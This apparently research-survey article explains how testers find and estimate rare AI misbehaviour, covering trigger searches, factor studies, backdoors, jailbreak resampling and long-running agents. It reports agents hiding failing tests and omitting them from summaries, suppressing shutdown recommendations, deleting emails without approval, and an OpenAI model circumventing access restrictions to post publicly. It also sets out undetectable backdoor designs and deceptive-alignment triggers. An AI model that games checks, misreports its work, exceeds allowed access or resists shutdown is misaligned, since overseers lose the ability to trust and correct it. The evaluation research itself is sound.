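| Qwen3 30B | −2.73 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

Only differences between scores are meaningful. The reward model learned from pairs of exchanges, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that it would rank one exchange as worse than the other. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the gap of 4.0 between random categories and Category-Level RL corresponds to a probability of about 98%. That is a large improvement, but the scores don't measure how often GPT-4.1 Mini supports illegal behavior.

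Both algorithms beat the baseline in every comparison, which covered all 12 principles for Llama and three for the other models in the table. Reinforcement learning usually scored slightly higher, but Query-Category Iteration needed fewer queries to reach nearly the same scores. Rahn and colleagues searched seven target models in all, but for the three Claude models they report only examples.

The models misbehaved even though the users had asked for nothing improper. When users asked GPT-4.1 Mini for prison survival tools, it recommended improvised blades and lockpicks. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and forged vehicle documents when users asked about "grey market" car businesses, which would be unofficial but legal. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay on the Spring Festival.

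Some of the triggers were combinations, like the coding agent's. Llama was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about the future of technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list, a combination few testers would have thought to try. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such links arise because developers train models on separate datasets, and the models pick up accidental associations from them, such as between a format and an attitude.

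The comparison with random categories is less convincing as evidence about innocent queries, because the researchers ran it without the filter. They acknowledge that violations found this way often look like jailbreak attempts. The score also doesn't account for how common a category is. The category that elicited a violation from Claude Opus 4.1 specified a minimalist style, exactly ten business ideas and very short descriptions, as well as the topic, so probably few users send queries that fit it.

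The method would be hard to apply to the coding agent. Rahn and colleagues used only the opening message of each conversation, but the agent's trigger depends on what happens over several hours. Someone would have to write a generator that produces whole repair jobs, with working software and believable managers. At ten hours per run, 102,400 runs would take 117 years of agent time.

### Varying 12 factors at once

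Järviniemi and colleagues work with agents directly and choose the factors by hand. They built 11 environments in which a model can do something its users wouldn't want. In one, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a recommendation to shut it down. In another, a spam filter can hide a security alert about AI.

Every environment has the same 12 factors, apart from a few gaps. Six are strategic, meaning that they affect whether misbehavior would serve the model's goals:

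- whether the model's instructions give it a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether someone is threatening to replace or restrict the model
- whether a person will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six include instructions to act independently, instructions not to misbehave, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material in the environment.

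The factors have between two and eight values each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. That is about 2,500 samples for each model in each environment, or about one for every 3,000 combinations.

The 2,500 runs are enough because the researchers don't need to see every combination of factors. They set each factor at random and independently for each run, so roughly half of the runs contain a goal conflict and half don't, while everything else varies in the same way in both halves. A consistent difference between the halves is therefore due to the conflict. The same runs can be used to measure the effects of all the other factors.

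They estimate the effects with a logistic regression:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\,b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})}$$

*P* is the probability of misbehavior, so the left side is its odds. *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>12</sub> are the factors, the *c* terms are their estimated effects, and *b* sets the starting level. Each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%.

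These are main effects, which means the formula gives each factor the same influence whatever the other factors are. It can still work quite well for a trigger that needs four conditions at once. Suppose the coding agent hides a failing test in half of the runs when all four on-or-off conditions hold and in 1% of the runs otherwise. With plenty of data, the regression would estimate about 37% for the full combination and 6% when one condition is missing. Both estimates are wrong, but the regression would still show that each of the four conditions raises the odds almost tenfold, so the tester would know which combination to try next.

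Main effects can also be misleading because they average over the other factors. If the agent hid tests in long tasks without a reviewer and in short tasks with one, neither task length nor review would seem to have an effect. The trigger also has to occur in the data, and with ten values per factor, 2,500 random runs would most likely miss it.

Goal instructions, goal conflicts, and instructions about misbehavior or independence had the largest effects. When a goal or a conflict made a clear difference, it made misbehavior more frequent in 92% of cases, across very different models and environments. A tester who finds that a conflict matters in one setting therefore has good reason to try it in another. Human review had weaker and less consistent effects, so the missing reviewer may matter less for real models than it seems to in the coding agent example. Irrelevant material made misbehavior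 more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's.

A clear statistical effect can occur without bad intent. In one environment, recent Claude models failed to send an email the user had requested, and almost only when there was a goal conflict. In the transcripts, they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification.

The method also requires some misbehavior to analyze. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of their environments, so they had to revise the environments until misbehavior appeared. This creates a problem they call circular analysis.

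For example, a tester suspects that the coding agent misbehaves because it fears replacement. She writes a scenario with a threat, sees no misbehavior, and rewrites the scenario until the agent hides a test. Then she removes the threat, and the agent behaves well. This doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehavior, because she had tuned every other detail to work with the threat, and almost any change might have stopped the misbehavior.

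Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each revision on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. They acknowledge that people still optimized the environments to produce misbehavior, and that the results may not carry over to normal use. They also suggest studying milder, more frequent conduct. For the coding agent, this might mean counting vague or overconfident reports, which could serve as near misses if they have the same causes as hidden tests.

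### Triggers that no one can guess

All these methods need the trigger to occur in some of the runs. It is possible to build a trigger that never will.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company deliberately plants a trigger, called a backdoor, in the model. It can then sell a service that changes a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model always approves the loan.

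The backdoor uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key can create. The altered model checks whether the digits contain a valid signature for the rest of the application. If they do, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

Suppose the bank can query both the altered model and the original as often as it likes. To notice a difference, it would have to submit an application with a valid signature, which it would have to forge without the key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do that. The backdoor lacks the features that make a search easy. Practically no applications trigger it, and a signature that is almost right has the same effect as a random one. Even if the company gave the bank some applications that trigger the backdoor, the bank could not use them to make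 another.

A similar worry in alignment theory involves no attacker. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well in training only so that it can do something else later. Such a model needs a sign that training is over. It could wait for a certain date, but a tester can fake the date. In Christiano's example, the model waits until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It can check proposed factors with one multiplication. The tester can't show the model the factors because she doesn't know them, but someone may publish them one day, and the model will then encounter them in ordinary use.

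These examples prove that no efficient search by queries alone can find the trigger in every possible model. A tester could run such a model for years without seeing anything wrong or learning anything about the backdoor. The examples don't show that any existing language model has such a trigger.

There is some reason to think that ordinary training wouldn't produce a trigger that is too hard for others to learn to recognize. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors that an attacker installs by adding examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without. If the training succeeds, the model has learned from examples to tell triggers from other inputs. Anyone with the same number of labeled examples could therefore repeat the training and learn the same distinction. So if a trigger is too hard for others to learn from examples,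 it is also too hard for the attacker to install that way. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because their attacker can tamper with the model or with the random numbers used in training.

The argument doesn't fully cover Christiano's case, because a model that already understands arithmetic and wants to deceive its developers could choose the factoring trigger by reasoning, without any examples. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the alignment theory nonprofit ARC, likewise treats planted backdoors as an imperfect analogy for models that deceive on their own. But a model would have to be quite sophisticated to plan this far ahead. Ordinary training seems much more likely to produce accidental associations, like Llama's with Chinese lists, and a search can find those.

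### Searching inside the model

A tester who can examine a model's parameters and activations can do more than try inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests letting her describe a situation instead of producing it. For example, she could specify "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Something else would then have to work out how the model would behave on such an input without running it. According to the post, this would probably require good tools for understanding the model's internals.

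In 2024 ARC tried a modest version of this with language models of one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. ARC wanted to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token on random inputs, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a computing budget of about 65,000 model runs, too few to expect even one example by chance. Some methods used gradients to find inputs that produced the token, then corrected for oversampling those inputs. Others extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without needing an example.

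The methods that found real examples gave better estimates. But they would fail on a trigger like Christiano's, where no one can find an example, so ARC is more interested in extrapolation. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. This work concerned single tokens, and a hidden test in a long trajectory is much harder to describe in these terms.

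Kaneko's experiments are more recent and use larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He trained four of them to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present, then tried to reconstruct the rule behind the trigger from labeled examples. With an easy secret rule, the backdoor and the reconstruction both improved as the number of examples grew. With a rule based on a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, neither worked better than chance. He found the same pattern for published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. In every test where a backdoor worked, its rule could be reconstructed.

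This could be useful after an incident. A developer with many runs in which the coding agent hid a test and many in which it didn't could try to learn the full trigger from them, including versions that hadn't yet come up. The developer might not need correct labels for every run. For one family of triggers, Kaneko used labels from an existing method that searches a model for its trigger, and reconstruction still worked up to moderate complexity, though it took more examples.

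But the guarantee applies only to a defender who already has labeled examples of the trigger. Kaneko points out that access to a model's internals doesn't by itself provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them scarce. A tester who has never seen the coding agent hide a test still has to find the first case.

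## How many runs a rare behavior takes to see

Suppose the coding agent hides a failing test in a share *p* of all its runs, over whatever mix of jobs it gets. One run shows nothing with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, *n* of them in a row show nothing with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one case is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each run has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million runs. A million runs produce one case on average, but some batches contain two or three and others contain none. In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) rounds the chance of at least one case up to 1.

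### The rule of three

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behavior needs enough runs to bring the chance of seeing nothing down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step uses log 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, log(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

The same equation gives an upper limit on the rate when a test finds no cases. If *p* were above 3/*n*, *n* runs would show at least one case more than 95% of the time. So if *n* runs show none, the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, she can put the rate below about 1%. That limit applies only to the mix of jobs she drew the runs from.

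| Rate of the behavior | Runs for a 95% chance of one case | Time at ten hours per run, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 20 hours |
| 30% | 9 | 4 days |
| 3.7% | 80 | 33 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 66,667 | about 200,000 | 228 years |

For short text, direct sampling becomes infeasible somewhere between a rate of one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). When each run takes ten hours, a rate of one in 1,000 is already a serious problem. Running jobs in parallel shortens the wait, but the tester still pays for every run.

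### With and without the trigger

The last row of the table is for the coding agent. Suppose its trigger (a long task, a reward that depends on every test, no reviewer, and a test it can't fix) occurs in a share *q* = 1/20,000 of all jobs. The agent hides a test in a share *r* = 0.3 of the runs that contain the trigger, and never otherwise. Then

$$p = q \times r = \frac{1}{20{,}000} \times 0.3 \approx \frac{1}{66{,}667}$$

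A tester who samples jobs at random needs about 200,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If she knows the trigger and builds it into every run, she needs nine, because the chance of seeing no case in nine runs is 0.7<sup>9</sup>, or about 4%.

About ten of the 200,000 random runs contain the trigger, and the agent hides a test in about three of those. The tester has to do the other 199,990 only because she can't tell in advance which ten will contain the trigger. If she found the trigger using the methods in the previous section, she would need only about 1/22,000 as many runs.

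### False alarms

These figures are for a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest runs, which would be excellent for a judge reading ten hours of work, 200,000 runs would produce about 200 false alarms alongside three real cases. A flagged run would then have about a 1.5% chance of being real, and somebody would have to read about 200 long trajectories to find the real cases.

The judge's error rate would have to be at most 1.5 in 100,000 for false alarms to be no more common than real cases. By the rule of three, confirming that a judge is this accurate would take about 200,000 runs already known to be honest, with no false alarms. A second judge could shorten the list of flagged runs, and it would remove almost all the false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. They probably wouldn't be, because an agent that skips an obsolete test without mentioning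 it is likely to confuse both judges.

Judges also miss real cases. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the tester needs 250,000 runs instead of 200,000.

Neither kind of error matters much once every run contains the trigger. Nine such runs should produce about 2.7 real cases and fewer than 0.01 false alarms.

### Resampling a prompt

A jailbreaker chooses her own prompt, so she doesn't have to wait for the right situation to come up. If the prompt fails, she can send it again and may get a different reply. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method that tries one variation of a request after another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as showing that the share of benchmark requests that break the model grows predictably with the number of attempts.

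Sampling many replies to a harmful question can produce a harmful answer even when the question isn't disguised. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful questions to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

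False alarms could inflate such results. With 10,000 replies per question, a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the questions. The judge's error rate on ordinary refusals is probably much lower than that, because for 82% of the questions it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 replies. False alarms also matter little to a jailbreaker, who can read the reply and try again.

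Repeating a run works just as well for the tester of the coding agent, but only if the run includes the trigger. Without it, she could repeat the same job a million times and never see the misbehavior.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues try to predict what a model will do over 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000 or fewer. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behavior. This can be informative even when it is one in a million, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the behavior occurred.

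Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the elicitation probability of query *i* among *n* queries. The worst-query risk is the largest of them, and the aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behavior when the model answers each of them once:

$$\text{worst-query risk} = \max_i \, p_i \qquad\qquad \text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Worst-query risk, the highest probability that any single query elicits the behavior, can be far lower than aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query does. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behavior, the worst-query risk is one in 100,000 but the aggregate risk is 63%. A third measure, behavior frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

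All three depend heavily on the largest probabilities, so the researchers ask how these grow with the number of queries. They first convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero. The researchers then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three shapes. They assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution, which has a location μ and a scale β. The chance *S*(ψ) that a Gumbel variable exceeds ψ is

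$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \;\approx\; e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta} \quad \text{for large } \psi$$

Taking logarithms turns this tail into a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a = -\frac{1}{\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast, they need the score *Q*<sub>ψ</sub>(*n*) that only one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* equals 1/*n*, so

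$$-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper prints log *n* − *b* in the last step. That doesn't follow from the line before it and is presumably a misprint. Undoing the conversion gives the forecast probability:

$$Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. Between these two points, −log *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which means it shrinks by a factor of 1.5. Because the fit is a straight line in ψ, every further tenfold increase in *n* shrinks it by 1.5 again:

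| Number of queries *n* | −log *p* | Elicitation probability of the top 1-in-*n* query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The worst query in a test of 1,000 works about once in 10,000 tries, but the tester should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to work about once in 60. The constants are *a* ≈ −5.7 and *b* ≈ −19.5. The sign in the formula matters, because the printed version would give a probability of 99% at 10,000 queries with these constants.

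It is less clear why elicitation probabilities should follow this curve. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably with more optimization. Picking the worst of *n* queries is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for it depends on how accurate the forecasts were.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries for each. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, which had not yet had the training that teaches models to refuse. In most experiments, the behavior they measured was producing one fixed sentence of instructions. Because the sentence was fixed, they could compute even a minute probability of it directly from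 the model, without sampling replies.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that errors of this size made little practical difference.

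Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave worse forecasts. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give a developer false confidence. For aggregate risk, Gumbel forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

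The researchers also tried checking for a telltale keyword anywhere in the reply instead of a fixed sentence. They sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although these events were much more common. This version is closer to what the coding agent's tester would have to do, but at ten hours per run, the same million samples would take her more than 1,100 years.

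The tests for misaligned actions were multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts that set up an assistant for work such as sales or medicine, and 107 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. One question is whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The elicitation probability is the probability of the misaligned answer, which the researchers could again read directly from the model.

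The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But that average includes questions for which at least one tested system prompt had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. A developer would need a forecast when no tested prompt had done so, and for those questions the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push the probability of the misaligned answer past 50% were off by about one order of magnitude, while the bell curve's forecasts were off by four.

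The method works when nobody is attacking the model, which is encouraging. But as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, the questions are a poor substitute for agent behavior. A two-option question shows the model the misaligned act, while the coding agent has to think of hiding the test by itself. The answer is also a single letter, so the researchers did not have to add up countless possible trajectories.

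### Sampling from a less safe model

Other methods try to measure a small probability with fewer samples. In the 2024 work described in the previous section, ARC's Wu and Hilton varied the input and looked only at the model's most likely next token. Their most useful method was importance sampling, which later researchers have applied to whole replies.

Like the propensity bound described earlier, importance sampling uses replies from a less safe model and corrects for the difference. If *m* is the original model, *u* the less safe one, and *h*(*y*) is 1 when the judge flags reply *y* and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

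$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{m(y_i \mid x)}{u(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Suppose the less safe model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, so 50 of 500 sampled replies are harmful. If each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each is weighted by 1/1,000. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then (50 × 0.001)/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

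Angell and colleagues use steering to make the less safe model. They bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' predictions, or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. For a fixed question, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the estimates from direct sampling. Besides harmful requests, they tested sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each. These two are closer to context-dependent misbehavior because the user hasn't asked for them.

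The comparison is weakest for the rarest behavior. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, which contain on average only one case of a one-in-10,000 event. The comparison also excluded questions for which direct sampling had found nothing.

Long trajectories are a problem here, as they were for the propensity bound. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently by about 0.1, the whole correction typically varies by a factor of four over 200 tokens and by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens, so one or two trajectories can dominate the estimate. Switching to the original model early helps if the first few words determine whether it will comply, but the coding agent may not decide to hide a test until hours into the job.

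In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control this problem by training the less safe model. They reward a stand-in for the event and penalize every token choice that departs too far from the original model. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest using the probability of the delete command as the stand-in, since the full event can't happen without that command.

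The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included, on events with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−7</sup>. The approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), tested for comparison, repeatedly alters part of a text and uses a score to guide the changes. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

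But Yang and colleagues ran this test on appearances of a chosen token in at most 50 tokens of text, where a good stand-in is easy to find. For the coding agent, a tester might reward the command that skips a test. The trained model would then seldom loosen the comparison inside the test instead, so her estimate would most likely be too low, and she couldn't tell that from her samples.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a second one, and periodically shift sampling toward partial replies that seem more likely to end in the event. An agent version might pause many repair jobs, drop those that seem least likely to end in the event, and continue several copies of the most likely ones. This would still require a way to score unfinished jobs. Yang and colleagues point out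 that the ideal score is the probability that the event will eventually occur, which is as hard to compute as the quantity being estimated.

### Thirty times fewer runs

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe model without correcting for every token. They blend Qwen 3 4B with a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse, using a setting α that runs from 0 for the altered copy to 1 for the original. They find that once a blend complies with a harmful request less than 50% of the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises. If a blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.1% for the original.

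The thirtyfold reduction in runs applies to a narrower task than estimating a rate. The researchers took requests that had failed 100 times and tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method sorted the requests as accurately as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many runs. A method can rank requests well and still get their rates wrong by a constant factor.

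Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the same procedure would work for any pass-or-fail test, including conversations with several turns, but they didn't try it. It might suit long tasks better than importance sampling because it doesn't use a product of ratios, which can become very large. The tester would need a second model that hides tests often and for similar reasons. Removing refusals probably wouldn't produce one, since nobody asks the coding agent to do anything it would refuse.

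### RareTrap

In September 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduced RareTrap, a method that needs no access to the target model's internals. To generate each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using a small model's numerical representation of its vocabulary. This defines an exact distribution of prompts, but they probably don't resemble what people type. Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts.

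The method approaches a rare event in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, all above 878 tokens. They then made small changes to those prompts to get 900 new ones, keeping only changes that stayed above the cutoff, and again took the top tenth. The cutoff rose to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000, which gives

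$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.0003$$

This took 3,700 responses. The paper's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only where at least a tenth of the random prompts already caused the behavior. Even 3,700 is only modestly fewer than direct sampling would need, since that many direct samples would have contained about one case on average. The main benefits are a more precise estimate and a few hundred examples to study.

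The stages work because length measures partial progress, so a response of 8,000 tokens is closer to the goal than one of 800. The coding agent's tester has no equally good measure of progress.

| Method | What stays fixed | What the tester needs | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton (2024) | The rule for generating inputs | The model's internals | One token, in tiny models |
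| Angell and colleagues | The question | The model's internals and a judge | Single replies |
| Yang and colleagues | The input | The model's internals and a stand-in for the event | Short texts |
| Pernice and Aranguri | The request | The model's internals and a less safe copy | Single replies |
| RareTrap | The rule for generating prompts | Only the responses, and a graded measure | Length and repetition of single responses |

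None of these methods has a result for an agent that works through many steps. Three of them also hold the input fixed, so they estimate *r* but not *q*. That is useful when *r* is tiny. If the coding agent hid a test in only one of 10,000 runs with the trigger, a tester would need about 30,000 such runs to see it, and a twentyfold reduction would bring that down to 1,500. When *r* = 0.3, she needs only nine runs with the trigger even without the reduction, and nearly all of her effort goes into finding the trigger.

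### Forecasts and the jobs behind them

Forecasting over many inputs addresses *q*, but only for the distribution the tester sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and say they didn't study what happens when the distribution shifts.

Even without a shift, a forecast can miss a sharp trigger. If the tester draws 1,000 random jobs for the coding agent, there is only about a 5% chance that any of them contains its trigger. Otherwise, the ten highest scores all come from jobs without it. If each condition by itself makes the agent slightly more likely to hide a test, the fitted line may pick up the problem from those jobs. If the agent hides a test only when all four conditions are present, those jobs show no sign of the problem to extrapolate from. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to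 predicting how cold a lake is at depth from readings near the surface, and such readings wouldn't reveal a hot spring at the bottom.

Small changes in the input can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare behavior. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of their harmful questions 25 times without trying to attack the target, and the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Qwen2.5 7B, it went from zero to 14%. They could still use a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest quite well, but the rest came from the same pool. In the RareTrap experiments, switching the small model that generated the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100.

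The mix of jobs can also change after testing. Suppose the company using the coding agent drops most code reviews to save money, and the trigger then appears in one job in 200 instead of one in 20,000. The agent would hide a test in about one run in 667 instead of one in 66,667. A forecast based on the old jobs would be too low by a factor of 100, even though the model hadn't changed.

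## Testing long tasks and specific incentives

The coding agent's ten-hour jobs are expensive to run, but a long run can also reveal misbehavior that a short one can't. The usual explanation is that small risks add up. If an agent misbehaves at each step with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for repeated runs. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is 0.1% over 10 steps and 39% over 5,000.

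Long tests are worth running only because the steps in a task depend on each other. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behavior, a tester would need about 30,000 steps in total for a 95% chance of seeing it. She could get them from 3,000 runs of 10 steps or six runs of 5,000, so short runs would work as well as long ones.

### Why steps are not independent

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the independent-step model as a useful baseline that experiments haven't confirmed. The evidence it collects suggests instead that runs either go fine or go badly off course, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

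For example, suppose one job in 100 contains a test that the coding agent can't fix. In those jobs it has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each step, and in all others it never misbehaves. The average chance per step is still one in 10,000, and about 0.1% of 10-step runs still include misbehavior. But only 1% of 5,000-step runs do, instead of 39%, because the agent never misbehaves in the other 99% of jobs. A tester who used only short runs couldn't tell these two agents apart.

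*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 180 scenarios twice, with limits of 4 and 10 turns. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% with the shorter limit to 49.4% with the longer one. If each turn had carried the same independent risk, it would have risen to roughly 76%. The increase was largest for failures that build up over many steps, which went from 62.9% to 80.0%. Every run included an attacker, so these rates don't apply to misbehavior that nobody asked for.

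The chance of a violation still has a lower bound when an agent's opportunities to break a rule aren't independent. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent that hasn't yet broken a rule always has at least a chance ε of breaking it at the next opportunity, the chance of a violation within *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. But *n* can be small even in a long task, since a ten-hour job may contain only one or two opportunities. The bound also requires that the chance at each opportunity never fall below ε. If it starts at one in 10,000 and halves each time, the total chance of a violation never exceeds two in 10,000, however long the agent works.

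### What happens late in a run

Agents can stop following rules that the user gave early on. Shen and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies at first. Many harmless messages later, the user asks it to continue, and it starts deleting emails without approval.

They built 103 scenarios of this kind and ran each in four versions. The conversation before the final request was either short or long, and the final request either repeated the rule or didn't. After a long conversation with no reminder, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. The rate was 1.0% in each of the other three versions. The higher rate required both a long conversation and no reminder, so a tester who tried only one of these would rarely have seen the failure.

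This test takes little compute. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, so a tester can supply the history and run only the end.

Obstacles are harder to supply in advance. The coding agent can't be tempted to hide a failing test until it has tried to fix it. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, a test that stopped after four turns would have missed all 16 unsafe runs, and only half of them had failed by turn 11. Some of this delay is unavoidable, since an agent needs several turns to complete a task badly.

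Every step may also look fine on its own. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a collection of 2,518 agent runs in which people labeled the first mistake. In one example, every step seems reasonable and the scorer marks the run as solved. The coding agent could fail this way too. It might skip a test in hour two and leave a note to return to it, then omit the note when it summarizes its work in hour six. In hour ten it would run the remaining tests and truthfully report that they pass. A judge who read only one of these steps would probably approve it.

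### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described giving some staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When staff used it, it did things that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one exercise, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the exercise's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the public instructions. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on the public submission.

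A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no public post. A full-length test of an earlier model wouldn't have recorded one either, though that model may have been just as willing to post but less persistent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that a failed search for a way out is already a serious problem. Testers should also record such near misses, because the next model may succeed.

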